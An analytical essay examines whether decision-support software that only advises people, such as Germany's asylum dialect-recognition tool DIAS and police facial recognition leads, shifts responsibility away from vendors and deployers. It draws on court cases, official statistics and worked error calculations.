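# Whether algorithms that only advise human decision makers escape responsibility for the harm they cause

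## The claim that a system which only recommends does not decide

Decision support is software whose output goes to a person who formally makes the decision. Police forces, courts, asylum agencies, lenders, employers and health insurers use it. The output may be a list of possible matches for a face in a photograph, a forecast of how long a patient will need nursing care, or a score, which is a number or category that expresses a predicted likelihood or degree of fit. Usually one organisation (the vendor) builds or supplies the system and another (the deployer) uses it.

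When such a decision turns out badly, vendors and deployers often answer that the software only advised and that a person decided. The recommendation-only defence is the claim that a system needs less scrutiny, or that its makers and users bear less responsibility, because it only advises. Lawmakers accept a version of this idea in many rules on government algorithms, which permit the software on condition that a person makes the final decision.

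The wording of this claim varies by field. New York City's police department (NYPD) instructs investigators in its patrol guide to treat a possible facial recognition match as "an investigative lead only". Its published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), adds that the process alone does not give grounds for a stop, an arrest or a search warrant. Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF), which handles asylum claims, uses software that estimates an applicant's dialect from a speech sample. The German government, quoted by the Sussex Centre for Migration Research, says the results "can neither confirm nor refute" a claimed origin and only give an indication. The agency's internal instruction, the *Dienstanweisung für das AVS Sprachbiometrie*, describes the software as supportive and non-obligatory. NaviHealth, which manages nursing home care for US insurers, told Ross and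 Herman, reporters at the health news outlet STAT, that its prediction tool serves "as a guide" and does not determine coverage. Workday, a hiring-software company, states in *Trust by Design* that its AI "does not make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control. A spokesperson repeated the point in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* in June 2026, after a judge had allowed a discrimination suit against the company to proceed.

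All of these statements describe a system's formal role, which is what a policy, contract or public statement says its output is for. Its actual role is how much the output changes people's decisions, which no policy document can establish. AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*, for instance, reports that the German software has strongly influenced some asylum cases despite the promise that it would supply only "clues".

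### Three questions with one answer

People tend to answer "a person decides" to three different questions: whether anyone should scrutinise the system, whether its makers and users are responsible for what follows, and whether software can be responsible for anything at all. This answers some of the questions reasonably well and others poorly.

The claim is weak because software can produce the rule that a person then applies. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, distinguishes automating the application of a rule from automating its discovery. A computer can find a pattern in past data, for example that certain borrowers repay, and a loan officer can then apply the resulting rule by hand. The discovery of the rule was still automated, and someone needs to check whether there are good reasons for the rule. The chapter gives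 the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. The coach is human and applies the rule consistently, but there is no good reason for it.

A system's advisory role can strengthen the case for scrutinizing it. *Epistemic domination by data extraction* (Scheel, 2024) describes a June 2021 ruling in which the administrative court of Berlin found BAMF's extraction and analysis of asylum seekers' phone data unlawful. An Afghan woman had sued after the agency rejected her application, citing a report on her phone. Her lawyers argued that there were less intrusive ways to establish her origin, and the court shared their view that phone analysis is meant to give caseworkers clues, not conclusive evidence. This limitation helped her case because a search of someone's phone is harder to justify when it can prove little.

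*From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2024) describes responsibility as being in charge of answering for a decision, by justifying it, amending it or bearing its consequences. The paper splits this duty between the decision-maker, who has the power to decide, and the analyst, who designs the algorithm. Holding one party responsible need not reduce the other's responsibility. A reviewer can be answerable for missing an error they should have caught, while the company that built the tool is answerable for producing it. Philosophers disagree, however, about how much an adviser can be blamed once someone else has chosen to follow the advice.

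The critics and the defenders mostly agree that software itself cannot be responsible. Bellenguez and colleagues argue that this is because an algorithm has no will or consciousness. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, accepts this and concludes that responsibility stays with the people who designed the tool, set its thresholds, supplied its data, bought it and profited from it. She recalls a 2024 case in which Air Canada's customer-service chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after booking. The airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate entity, answerable for its own statements, but the tribunal held the airline answerable. The recommendation-only defence also distances the institution from the outcome, but it tries to shift responsibility to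 a human being instead of the machine.

### The defence as an argument

In its strongest form the defence has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The output has no effect on anyone until a person acts on it.
2. That person can reject it.
3. That person has other information about the case.
4. So responsibility for the outcome rests with that person.

Each premise has some support. A list of candidate faces in a police database does nothing to the people on it until an investigator follows it up. On the power to reject, Workday argued in court that it has "no ability to force a customer to make decisions", according to TechTarget's *Workday's AI lawsuit defense puts responsibility on users*. On other information, the NYPD requires investigators to find corroborating evidence before an arrest, and BAMF's guidelines, which Scheel quotes, require caseworkers to assess everything available to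 them and to let applicants resolve contradictions at a hearing.

Bellenguez and colleagues, who are critical of the defence, supply the best theoretical support for premise 3. Designers work in advance and on the general case. The decision-maker has seen the exceptions, has heard from the people affected, and has what Aristotle called practical wisdom, much of which nobody can write down as rules. So even a well-meaning designer could not have taken over all of the judgement, and it seems fair to hold the decision-maker answerable for the part that remains.

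Scheel's fieldwork supports premise 2, because it found caseworkers who can and do ignore a machine's output. He spent two days observing procedures at a Berlin reception centre and conducted 12 interviews with staff. One of BAMF's tools converts Arabic names into standard Latin spelling and can also list likely countries of origin from the name. Caseworkers liked the spelling function but told him they would never use the list, because they considered a name a weak indicator without legal weight. Scheel concludes that the popular criticism that asylum decisions are passing from humans to machines is misplaced. His evidence comes from a small sample at one agency and relies heavily on what caseworkers said about themselves, but it is enough to show that premise 2 is sometimes true.

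There is also a practical case for the conclusion. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on decision support and organisational responsibility, reports that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and take in more information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites evidence that social accountability reduces overreliance on software, and describes this as important for officials with high visibility, such as elected judges. Telling a reviewer that the decision is hers may therefore improve the review. But a reviewer who lacks time or access to the underlying data cannot check more thoroughly, however accountable she feels. And if telling her this also clears the vendor of responsibility, the vendor loses a reason to make fewer mistakes.

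### What the label changes

The counterargument is that the role an institution assigns to an output affects both what the institution's staff accept as knowledge and whom people blame when the outcome is wrong.

The part about knowledge is an objection to premises 1 and 3. One of Scheel's interviewees, a decision-maker he calls R, described the hearing of a woman who said she belonged to the Armenian minority in Turkmenistan and had never been to Armenia. Analysis of her phone showed many contacts in Armenia and none in Turkmenistan. R already suspected that she was not from Turkmenistan. He ordered a Turkmen interpreter and asked her about the country's presidents, its capital and its musical instruments. He confronted her with the phone data only towards the end. His letter rejecting her claim cited her lack of Turkmen, her ignorance of the country, and the phone analysis.

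R made the decision, and he had grounds besides the phone. But well before he decided, the output had shaped which questions he asked and in what order. Some of the "other information" of premise 3 came from that interrogation, so it was not independent of the output in the way the defence requires. The standard of proof also changed. A clue can enter a file without meeting the tests for evidence, and here it became a stated ground for refusal. Scheel argues that this conversion strengthens the caseworker's epistemic authority, the standing to have one's word accepted as knowledge in a procedure. The applicant, whose account BAMF treats as unproven from the start, has correspondingly less of it.

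The part about blame is an objection to premise 2 and to the step from the premises to the conclusion. A reviewer can have the right to reject an output but little chance to exercise it. Montgomery argues that people who review job applicants see the software's finished recommendation but not the reasoning behind it, in a process built to handle many applications quickly. An approval is then logged as a human decision, with no record of whether it was the only practical option. She borrows the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the person who takes the blame for a failure caused by a system's design. Montgomery's essay is an argument, not an empirical study, and how well it fits a given workplace depends on facts such as the caseload and what happens to staff who disagree with the software.

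Bellenguez and colleagues add that fixed interfaces and preset rules can block an exception even when the decision-maker wants to make one. Over years, people who see their cases mainly through a tool also lose the ability to analyse them without it, and newcomers never acquire that ability. If that is right, the system gradually weakens the practical wisdom that supports premise 3, which is supposed to excuse the system. They also describe a grey area in which designer and decision-maker each believe that a problem is the other's responsibility. *Computer Says No* similarly reports that mental shortcuts lead people to assign responsibility for outcomes to the automated system, so a reviewer may sincerely blame the software even as the vendor blames the reviewer.

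### Automation bias and selective adherence

Two habits of human reviewers affect whether premise 2 holds in practice. Automation bias is the tendency to check a system's output less carefully than one would check one's own judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it can lead people to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, or to act on advice that is wrong. Evidence of the bias first came from aviation and monitoring tasks and now also comes from AI-assisted decisions such as medical diagnosis. The bias's size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites complex tasks and time pressure as conditions that may make it worse. The opposite habit is algorithm aversion, the reluctance to follow software even when doing so would help.

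Selective adherence means following a system's advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of AI-based decisions in national security, cites a 2022 paper by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc that examines selective adherence alongside automation bias in public administration. Selective adherence is harder to spot than plain deference because a selective reviewer rejects some outputs and so looks independent. For example, a caseworker who suspects that applicants from some region usually lie might accept a report that contradicts such an applicant, set aside one that supports him, and believe she has used her judgement both times.

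R's case shows how difficult the diagnosis is. The phone data agreed with his hunch. They may have been sound corroboration, or he may have given them weight because they agreed with him. To know which, we would need to know what he would have done with a phone full of Turkmen contacts. According to Juliane Beck's *Where Are You Really From?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), BAMF does not specifically train its staff to deal with either automation bias or selective adherence.

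### How a harm gets into an output

Before any reviewer sees an output, people have made choices that determine which mistakes it will contain and who will suffer from them. This counts against Premise 1, which suggests that an output is inert.

One choice is the target, the quantity that the system predicts or optimises. Bellenguez and colleagues use the example of a delivery route. A manager who plans by hand tries to minimise distance but never quite succeeds, which leaves some slack in the driver's day. An algorithm that minimises distance removes that slack, and with it the time the driver used to recover. The driver ends up exhausted, though nobody intended this. The analysts chose distance because it is the classical objective, and they rarely consider where the driver wants to eat lunch. The manager still approves each route, but the screen displays distance, so each route looks fine.

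Training data are another source of harm. Some systems learn to reproduce the past judgements of human assessors, including the unfair ones. Others learn from outcomes, but often only those that earlier decisions allowed to happen. A lender's records, for example, show whether past borrowers repaid but contain nothing on the people it turned away. A model trained on these records has little information about applicants who resemble the people rejected, but it still gives them a score.

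The threshold is the point at which a score turns into a category. Suppose a system estimates risk between 0 and 1 and displays "high" from 0.70 upwards. Two people who score 0.69 and 0.71 have almost the same estimated risk, but the reviewer sees one ordinary case and one red flag. Lowering the threshold flags more people who pose no risk, and raising it misses more who do. Whoever sets the threshold decides how to trade one kind of mistake against the other for every case.

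The effects of all these choices show up across many cases and hardly at all in one. A reviewer looking at a single file sees a plausible score. She may know far more about the applicant than the software does and still have no way to notice that the software marks down a whole group. Premise 3 concerns information about the individual, but finding this kind of error takes information about the system, which the vendor and the deployer are much better placed to collect.

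### When review reduces errors

Whether a human check helps is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *n* be the number of cases and *e* the share in which the system's output is wrong. Let *c* be the correction rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers put right, and let *o* be the share of right outputs that reviewers wrongly override. The number of errors left after review is then

final errors = n·e·(1 − c) + n·(1 − e)·o

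where n·e·(1 − c) counts the system's mistakes that got through and n·(1 − e)·o counts the mistakes that reviewers added.

A hypothetical system handles 10,000 cases and gets 8% of them wrong, which results in 800 errors if reviewers always follow it. If they wrongly override 2% of its 9,200 correct outputs, they add 184 errors.

| Correction rate | System errors that remain | Errors reviewers add | Total |
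|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 184 | 584 |
| 23% | 616 | 184 | 800 |
| 5% | 760 | 184 | 944 |

Reviewers who catch half of the wrong outputs reduce the total by more than a quarter. Reviewers who catch one in twenty leave 944 errors, more than the system makes alone. Review helps only if

e·c > (1 − e)·o

that is, if the errors it removes outnumber the errors it adds. With these figures the break-even correction rate is 23%. In both the good and the bad case a person formally decided all 10,000 files and could have rejected any output, so premise 2 is equally true of each.

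If the defence were right, the reviewers would be responsible for all 944 errors in the bad case. Of these, 184 are plainly theirs. The other 760 began in the software, and the reviewers failed to stop them. It also matters who could have reduced the total most easily. If the vendor halved the system's error rate to 4% and the reviewers did no better than before, 572 errors would remain, slightly fewer than if the reviewers became ten times better at catching mistakes. Anyone who assigns responsibility only to the person who signs off overlooks that option.

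The formula also shows that more human control can increase errors. If the system were wrong in only 1% of 10,000 cases, it would make 100 errors. Reviewers who caught all of them but overrode 2% of the right outputs would introduce 198 new errors, leaving more than the system would have made alone. Reviewers therefore have to be more careful about overruling a more accurate system.

The inequality treats every error as equally bad, which is often false. If the system's typical mistake is to refuse people who qualify, and the reviewers' typical mistake is to approve a few who don't, a higher total number of errors may be well worth accepting. Each side of the inequality should then be weighted by the harm its errors cause. The formula also assumes that overriding a wrong output produces the right result. This is true only of yes-or-no decisions, because when there are several ways to be wrong,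 a reviewer can replace one error with another.

Real values of *c* and *o* are hard to obtain and vary considerably between settings. One recent experiment indicates that *o* matters in practice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the general public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. These percentages are shares of all trials, not just those with incorrect advice, so they do not give a correction rate. To calculate one, a deployer would need to find out afterwards which outputs were wrong, including those nobody challenged, and a log of human approvals does not contain that information.

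## Dialect recognition in German asylum procedures

The German government has published how often BAMF uses its dialect software, what the software costs and how often its results agree with what applicants say. The government has no figure for how often the results are wrong in real cases, so nobody can calculate what share of the errors caseworkers correct. There is only indirect evidence of how much the software changes caseworkers' decisions, such as official statistics, internal instructions and a few interviews.

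BAMF introduced the software in 2017 and calls it DIAS, short for *Dialektidentifizierungsassistent* (dialect identification assistant). Manzotti, in *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers’ country of origin* (2024), links its introduction to the large number of arrivals in 2015 and 2016 and to the scandal over Franco A., a German far-right extremist who had obtained protection by posing as a Syrian. Caseworkers need to establish an applicant's country of origin because they assess the fear of persecution against conditions there. According to Juliane Beck's June 2026 article on Verfassungsblog, no other country actively uses such software for this purpose.

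### From phone call to interview

BAMF uses DIAS at the start of the procedure for people over 14 who speak a language the software covers and who either have no valid passport or equivalent or have papers that look forged or illegally obtained. The number of analyses roughly tripled from 9,923 in 2020 to 29,632 in 2022. The first figure comes from *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, the federal government's (Bundesregierung) August 2022 answer to a parliamentary question, and the second from *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, its answer to another in November 2023.

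A staff member dials an internal number, and the applicant describes a picture over the phone in their mother tongue for two to three minutes. The software records the speech and compares it with language models, which are statistical summaries of how speakers of each dialect sound. According to Beck, it uses the sound of the voice, pronunciation, how often particular speech sounds occur, and sentence structure. The models cover five groups of Arabic dialects (Maghrebi, Levantine, Egyptian, Iraqi and Gulf) as well as Dari and Farsi, the forms of Persian spoken in Afghanistan and Iran. BAMF added Pashto in July 2022 and stopped using it in April 2023. As of 2022, the software also had background models for 19 other languages, such as Turkish and Russian, to help it tell the target languages apart from everything else.

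The result is a list of percentages, for example 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. If nothing fits, the result is "other language" or "other dialect". The percentages are the software's estimate for one recording, not its accuracy, which is the share of test recordings it classifies correctly.

Scheel found that only the decision-maker, and not the employee who takes the sample, can open the result in the applicant's electronic file. The decision-maker compares the places where people speak the dialect with the origin that the applicant has claimed. If the two do not match, she can prepare specific questions for the interview, and BAMF's rules require her to give the applicant a chance to explain the contradiction. If serious doubts about nationality remain after the interview, BAMF can, in exceptional cases, commission a separate linguistic assessment based on a new recording.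 This assessment is the most substantial check on a wrong result, but the Bundesregierung said in a 2023 answer that BAMF does not count how often it commissions one.

### How accurate the results are

Beck reports that BAMF gives a recognition rate of "up to 85%". The government's figures for the Arabic dialects, which come from overall tests of the models, are about 80% from 2017 to 2020, 85% after BAMF first trained the models in 2021, and 87% in 2023. The models did worse on the newer languages, with 73% for Dari and Farsi and 78% for Pashto in 2022. The government's 2022 answer lists 6,680 training recordings for Levantine Arabic but only 614 for Dari.

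Some linguists doubt that the task is possible for certain languages. Mark Liberman directs the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, which supplied most of the training data. He told AlgorithmWatch that there is no well-defined difference between a language and a dialect, and that drawing bright lines between spoken Iranian Persian, Dari and Pashto is "probably pretty much hopeless", though he stressed that he is no expert on Persian languages. Speech also changes over time, and Beck notes that BAMF last checked its training data properly in 2023 and has bought none since.

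Test accuracy may also overstate accuracy in use. People from border regions, speakers of minority dialects and people who have lived in several countries often do not speak one clearly identifiable dialect. BAMF uses DIAS when it does not know where someone is from, so these people are probably more common in real cases than in a test set.

The official figures contain a further sign of uneven performance. They give the share of results that did not support the origin an applicant had stated, by nationality:

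| Nationality | 2020 | 2021 | First half of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 10.9% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Iraq | 12.9% | 11.6% | 15.1% |
| Syria | 27.0% | 30.9% | 29.3% |
| Egypt | 18.2% | 33.3% | 40.6% |
| Sudan | 36.0% | 46.2% | 70.6% |
| Yemen | too few cases | 8.7% | 72.2% |
| All | 21.3% | 22.5% | 23.7% |

If the software misjudged 15% of truthful speakers of every dialect, the Moroccan figure could hardly be as low as 3%. So the error rate must differ between groups, which a single figure of 85% doesn't show. There is no separate model for Sudanese or Yemeni Arabic. The jump for Yemen is hard to explain by a sudden wave of false claims, and the retraining of the models in 2021 is at least as plausible a cause. The sample is small, as BAMF analysed fewer than 200 Yemeni recordings in that half-year. Still, a decision-maker with one Yemeni file in spring 2022 would have seen an ordinary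 unfavourable result and could not have told from the file that most Yemenis were getting one.

Even a perfect dialect recogniser would not establish an applicant's nationality, which BAMF has to determine. As Manzotti points out, nationality is a legal status, whereas speech reflects at most where someone has lived and mixed with other people. One of Scheel's interviewees, a decision-maker he calls B, gave the example of Daraa, a Syrian town near the Jordanian border. B said everyone claimed to come from Daraa, because Syrians received refugee status at the time and Jordanians did not. DIAS might identify an applicant's dialect as Levantine Arabic, but people speak it on both sides of the border.

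### What "only an indication" means

In its 2022 answer, the government said that a result can neither confirm nor refute a claimed origin and has no value as proof. In 2023 it called results one hint among many. Yet the 2022 answer also reports that 79% of results in 2020 supported applicants' statements and 21% did not. BAMF's internal instruction on establishing identity, the *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, goes further and states that speech analysis can support the "verification or falsification" of the country of origin. Another instruction, the *Dienstanweisung für das AVS*, lists making asylum decisions more valid among the tool's aims.

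These statements contradict each other less than they appear to, because a result can make a claim more or less likely without settling it. Such a result is evidence in the ordinary sense, whatever its legal status, and a decision-maker needs to know how much weight to give it. BAMF could not tell Beck exactly how its staff weigh the result in the final decision. She also reports that BAMF does not properly train them in how the software works or what its limits are, in addition to not training them on automation bias. Manzotti similarly found no clear guidance on how much weight to give the result and fears that each decision-maker has to decide this for herself.

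The government has also used the software's advisory role as a reason for not having an error rate. In 2023, MPs asked in how many cases DIAS had produced wrong results. The government gave the recognition rate, said that no "error rate" in the sense of the question existed, and repeated that results are only an indication. This is a poor argument, because we can count how often advice is wrong, as we can with weather forecasts. Without such a count, decision-makers can't know how much weight to give the software's results.

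The phrase "one hint among many" reflects the third premise of the recommendation-only defence, that the person deciding has other information. Beck objects that the dialect is often the only reliable information about origin apart from the applicant's own statements. Figures for BAMF's other tools support her objection. Its name analysis gave no verifiable hint in 49% of cases in 2022, and the rest split almost evenly between results that supported the applicant and results that did not. The caseworkers Scheel interviewed ignored the name analysis anyway. For an applicant without papers, the "many" hints may be only the dialect result, perhaps some phone data, and the answers to questions that these results prompted.

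Other evidence suggests that caseworkers do not always follow DIAS. B seems to discount it, describing it as a "rough compass" that was too imprecise for the difficult cases. From 2020 to mid-2022, between 27% and 31% of results for Syrians did not support their stated origin. But Left Party MPs, in the preamble to their questions in the Bundesregierung's *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das Jahr 2025* (2026), note that BAMF recognised nearly all Syrian applicants as needing protection until it suspended decisions on them in December 2024. If caseworkers had generally followed the software, they would presumably have refused more Syrians, so they probably overrode many of its results. The figures cannot prove this, because BAMF may record a refusal under a different nationality when it concludes that someone is not Syrian.

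### How clues become evidence

Scheel accepts most of the recommendation-only defence in arguing that the tools strengthen the caseworker's position relative to the applicant.

The tool produces a result that everyone agrees is inconclusive, so the decision-maker has to interpret it. She uses it as a clue when planning the interview. One decision-maker told Scheel that clues serve to "confront and corner a person in the hearing". If the applicant's answers are poor, the decision-maker has several clues that point in the same direction. R, who interviewed the woman who said she was from Turkmenistan, told Scheel that he looks for three arguments and ends the hearing once he has them. He then writes a letter that turns these arguments into legal grounds. The software's output has then become part of the reasons for a refusal, even though the software never decides anything.

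In R's case, a judge at Berlin's administrative court upheld both the deportation order and the refusal of the asylum claim as "obviously unfounded". The judgment cited the more than 20 contacts in Armenia on the woman's phone, which contradicted her statement that she had no relations there. In the Afghan woman's case, the same court treated such data only as clues.

The process gives less weight to what applicants say. R and his colleagues call someone without papers or a match in a database a "blank sheet", meaning that nothing backs up the person's account. Scheel regards this as a form of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people as sources of knowledge. The results also help caseworkers appear better informed than they are. R said that applicants usually do not know what BAMF has taken from their phones, so if he asks about a few specific calls or contacts, they conclude that he already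 knows everything and start to speak more openly. Manzotti also objects that BAMF obtains the dialect result before the applicant has given a full account. She finds it hard to believe that this does not prejudice the interviewer.

The argument has weak points when applied to DIAS. Scheel's detailed example concerns phone data, and the only person he quotes at length on dialect results considers them nearly useless in difficult cases. R also had other grounds for refusing the woman and might have done so without the phone data. Scheel makes it plausible that a clue can turn into evidence, and he documents one case in which it did, but we would need a sample of decision letters to learn how often this happens with dialect results.

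### Whether extra evidence helps truthful applicants

A defender of the tools can reply that the evidence they produce can also support an applicant's claim. Someone who fled without papers has little proof of a true story, and a matching dialect or phone contacts that fit the story may be the best support available. Missing papers are common and a weak sign of dishonesty. The Left Party MPs put the share of asylum seekers without recognised identity documents at 49.9% in 2024, and 52.2% of such applicants received protection when BAMF examined their claims on the merits.

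BAMF's phone-data analysis confirms applicants' claims about fifteen times as often as it refutes them. At the Berlin reception centre that Scheel visited in 2019, police searched applicants who had neither papers nor a record in the European visa database. If the police found a phone, BAMF connected it to an extraction device. Software then summarised the country codes of contacts, calls and messages, the languages the owner used, the country endings of websites and the places where photos were taken. According to official figures, only about a third of successful extractions gave meaningful results. The results confirmed the claimed country of origin in about 30% of cases and refuted the claimed identity in about 2%. DIAS results also support applicants far more often than not.

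These confirmations count in favour of the tools, and critics who describe the tools only as lie detectors overlook them. Their value depends on what would have happened without them. If BAMF would have believed most of these people after an ordinary interview, the search intruded on their privacy for little benefit. If it would have refused them, the phone data may have saved them from refusal. The figures do not show which would have happened. Scheel would add that applicants need such support mainly because BAMF disbelieves them from the start. Even if that is true, an applicant facing a sceptical official would still benefit from phone data that support her account.

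The ratio of confirmations to refutations also does not tell us how reliable a refutation is. An illustrative calculation makes this clearer. Suppose that 1,000 people claim a certain origin and 50 of them are lying. The software is right 85% of the time in both groups, so it supports 85% of the truthful claims and contradicts 85% of the false ones. On average the results are:

| | Result supports the claim | Result contradicts the claim | Total |
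|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 807.5 | 142.5 | 950 |
| Untruthful | 7.5 | 42.5 | 50 |
| Total | 815 | 185 | 1,000 |

The software contradicts about 185 people, and about 142 of them told the truth. The chance that a contradicted applicant is lying is therefore 42.5 out of 185, or 23%. There are so many more truthful applicants than liars that contradicting a small share of them produces more cases than contradicting most of the liars. A decision-maker who reads "85% accurate" might wrongly think that a contradicted applicant is probably lying.

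In general, if *a* is the accuracy and *u* is the share of untruthful claims, the probability that a contradicted applicant is lying is

a·u / (a·u + (1 − a)·(1 − u))

If the software is 85% accurate, an applicant whose claim it contradicts is more likely than not to be lying only when more than 15% of applicants lie. If 5% lie, a contradiction is still informative, since it raises the probability that an applicant is lying from 5% to 23%. A supportive result raises the probability that an applicant is truthful from 95% to 99%, which makes little difference for someone officials would have believed anyway.

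The calculation partly supports the government. A result this weak should neither confirm nor refute anything, and a decision-maker who treats it as a reason to ask more questions is using it sensibly. The problem arises when she counts it as one of three arguments. Three independent clues of this strength would raise the probability of a lie from 5% to about 91%, so R's rule of thumb would be reasonable if his clues were independent, but often they won't be. Someone who left her country as a child may speak with a foreign accent, have few contacts at home and know little about its politics, all for the same innocent reason. In that case, the three clues together are little stronger as evidence of a lie than one of them alone.

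The figure of 50 liars is an assumption. Nobody knows the true number, but the official figures allow a rough estimate. In 2022, 22% of DIAS results did not support the applicant's statement. If the software was 85% accurate for everyone, that rate would imply that about 100 in every 1,000 applicants were untruthful. The results would then contradict 85 of these people and 135 truthful ones, so about three in five contradictions would still be wrong. The estimate is crude, since the table by nationality suggests that accuracy is far from uniform. It also assumes that people who lie about their country speak the wrong dialect, but a Jordanian who claims to be from Daraa speaks the right one. The more such liars the software misses, the smaller the share of its contradictions that are correct.

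### Courts and outside evaluation

No court case on DIAS was pending when Beck wrote in June 2026. Applicants may dispute a result at the interview and offer other evidence, but building a case is hard because they cannot find out how the software classified their speech or how much the result influenced the decision. Beck filed a freedom-of-information request with numerous questions about the software and staff training, and received short and evasive answers.

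An independent evaluation could fill some of these gaps. In 2022 the government said it was preparing to involve a German university. The technical university in Nuremberg carried out an evaluation in 2024, but by June 2026 BAMF had not published the resulting white paper, and there was no date for its release. So the best available evidence on accuracy is still BAMF's own recognition rate.

The phone searches have had much more legal scrutiny. In February 2023 the Federal Administrative Court confirmed the Berlin court's 2021 ruling. According to Tagesspiegel Background's *KI Einsatz beim BAMF* (2025), the court held that the searches are unlawful if BAMF does not consider less invasive means first. BAMF then changed its procedure and now checks whether another German authority has already verified the applicant's documents. If not, a fully qualified lawyer decides whether a search is necessary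 and proportionate before staff ask for the access codes. A lawyer must also approve any later use of the results.

The German government does not think the new rule requires BAMF to try the interview first as a less invasive means, because the government wants the phone data in time to prepare for the interview. In June 2025 the Berlin law firm Jentsch Rechtsanwälte (2025) again urged the federal data protection commissioner to ban the phone searches, arguing that the law behind them violates the EU's data protection regulation. The government plans to collect more data of this kind. The interior ministry's draft law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (Bundesministerium des Innern, 2026), would add a section to the Asylum Act on automated comparison with publicly available data from the internet.

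Phone searches and dialect recognition have probably received different legal scrutiny because they cause different kinds of harm. A phone search intrudes on the owner's privacy whatever it finds, so the owner can challenge the search itself. Recording an applicant as she describes a picture for two minutes is a minor intrusion, and the Asylum Act expressly allows it. The serious harm from DIAS would come from a decision that gives too much weight to a wrong result, and an applicant can challenge that only if she can find out how much weight the result was given.

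The EU's asylum agency plans a shared European language-detection tool. Manzotti expects it to draw largely on the German software, and she expects border authorities to use it during the screening before an asylum procedure begins. The new EU rules limit this screening to seven days at the border, and its outcome helps to determine whether someone gets the regular procedure or a faster one with fewer safeguards. Applicants can have their disagreement noted on the form, but this does not change the outcome. In Germany, applicants can explain at their interview why a dialect result is wrong. If the tool is used in border screening, the result could affect which procedure they get before they have had that interview.

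## Facial recognition matches used as police leads

A person whom facial recognition software wrongly picks out of a police database usually cannot dispute the match before officers arrest her, unlike an asylum seeker with a wrong dialect result. Many police forces try to prevent such arrests with a rule like New York's, which treats a match as an investigative lead and requires further investigation. How well the rule works depends on what officers accept as an investigation.

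### What a search returns

An investigator starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person that often comes from a security camera. The software converts the face into a template, a mathematical representation of it, and compares this with the templates of photos in a database, such as mugshots or driving licence pictures. It then returns a list of candidates with the closest match first, as Clare Garvie explained in a 2023 article for NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers. The list can be empty or run to hundreds of photos. An officer or analyst then decides which candidate, if any, is the person in the probe image.

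The software finds look-alikes whether or not the culprit is in the database. If he isn't, every candidate is wrong, but the list can still look plausible because it contains the people who resemble him most. A larger database is more likely to include both the culprit and other people who closely resemble him.

Many systems attach a similarity score to each candidate. A score of 93% means that the algorithm found two images very similar, not that there is a 93% chance they show the same person. The ACLU (American Civil Liberties Union) and the Innocence Project made this point in a court brief, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. In the same case, a former casino security guard declared that he had received up to a dozen false alerts a day with scores of 100%.

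People also make mistakes when they choose from the list. Garvie cites studies in which people did badly at matching photos of unfamiliar faces, and experienced officers did no better than anyone else. Choosing from a candidate list is especially hard because the software has already removed everyone who looks different. When she wrote, no study had measured the accuracy of the algorithm and reviewer together, so how often reviewers correct the algorithm's errors is unknown, as it is for dialect recognition.

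These weaknesses are the reason for the rule, which the Michigan State Police print in capitals at the top of their reports: "This document is not a positive identification. It is an investigative lead only". The rule is sensible in principle, because a poor lead does little damage if officers act only on evidence that doesn't depend on it. Police also follow up anonymous tips, and Garvie notes that some departments have used psychics.

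### Porcha Woodruff's arrest in Detroit

The best-documented failure of this check is the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, described in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). In January 2023 a man took Laurence Walker's car at gunpoint. Walker had spent part of that day with a woman who seemed to be the robber's accomplice. Detective LaShauntia Oliver found petrol station video of the woman and asked for a facial recognition search. The image used for the search was a low-quality screenshot in which the woman's hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline.

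The search returned 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them down to Woodruff, but the court record contains no explanation of how he did so. A colleague reviewed his choice and a manager confirmed it. The next day another detective put an eight-year-old mugshot of Woodruff in a photo line-up, and Walker picked it. Oliver wrote a warrant request, which a captain approved, a prosecutor authorised and a magistrate signed. On 16 February officers arrested Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant.

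Eight people had agreed with the match by then, counting Walker. As far as the court's account shows, their only evidence linking Woodruff to the carjacking was that she looked like the woman in the video. There was also evidence against the match. Woodruff's criminal record, which Oliver read before she wrote the request, mentioned a tattoo on the upper right arm, and Oliver had seen no tattoo on the woman in the video. The man police had caught driving the stolen car told them the woman was called Trinidad and was his friend on Facebook. Woodruff's lawyer argued that a fifteen-minute drive to her house would have been enough to rule her out.

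Oliver realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff. She told her superior, tried to reach the prosecutor's office and told the magistrate at the hearing that they had the wrong person. But she testified that she could not disregard a valid warrant, and the magistrate told her that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss it. Woodruff got out that evening on a $100,000 personal bond and went to hospital with contractions. The charges stood until 7 March. The second premise of the recommendation-only defence is that the person who receives an output can reject it. Oliver could have rejected the output until the magistrate signed the warrant, but she no longer had that power when she saw the error.

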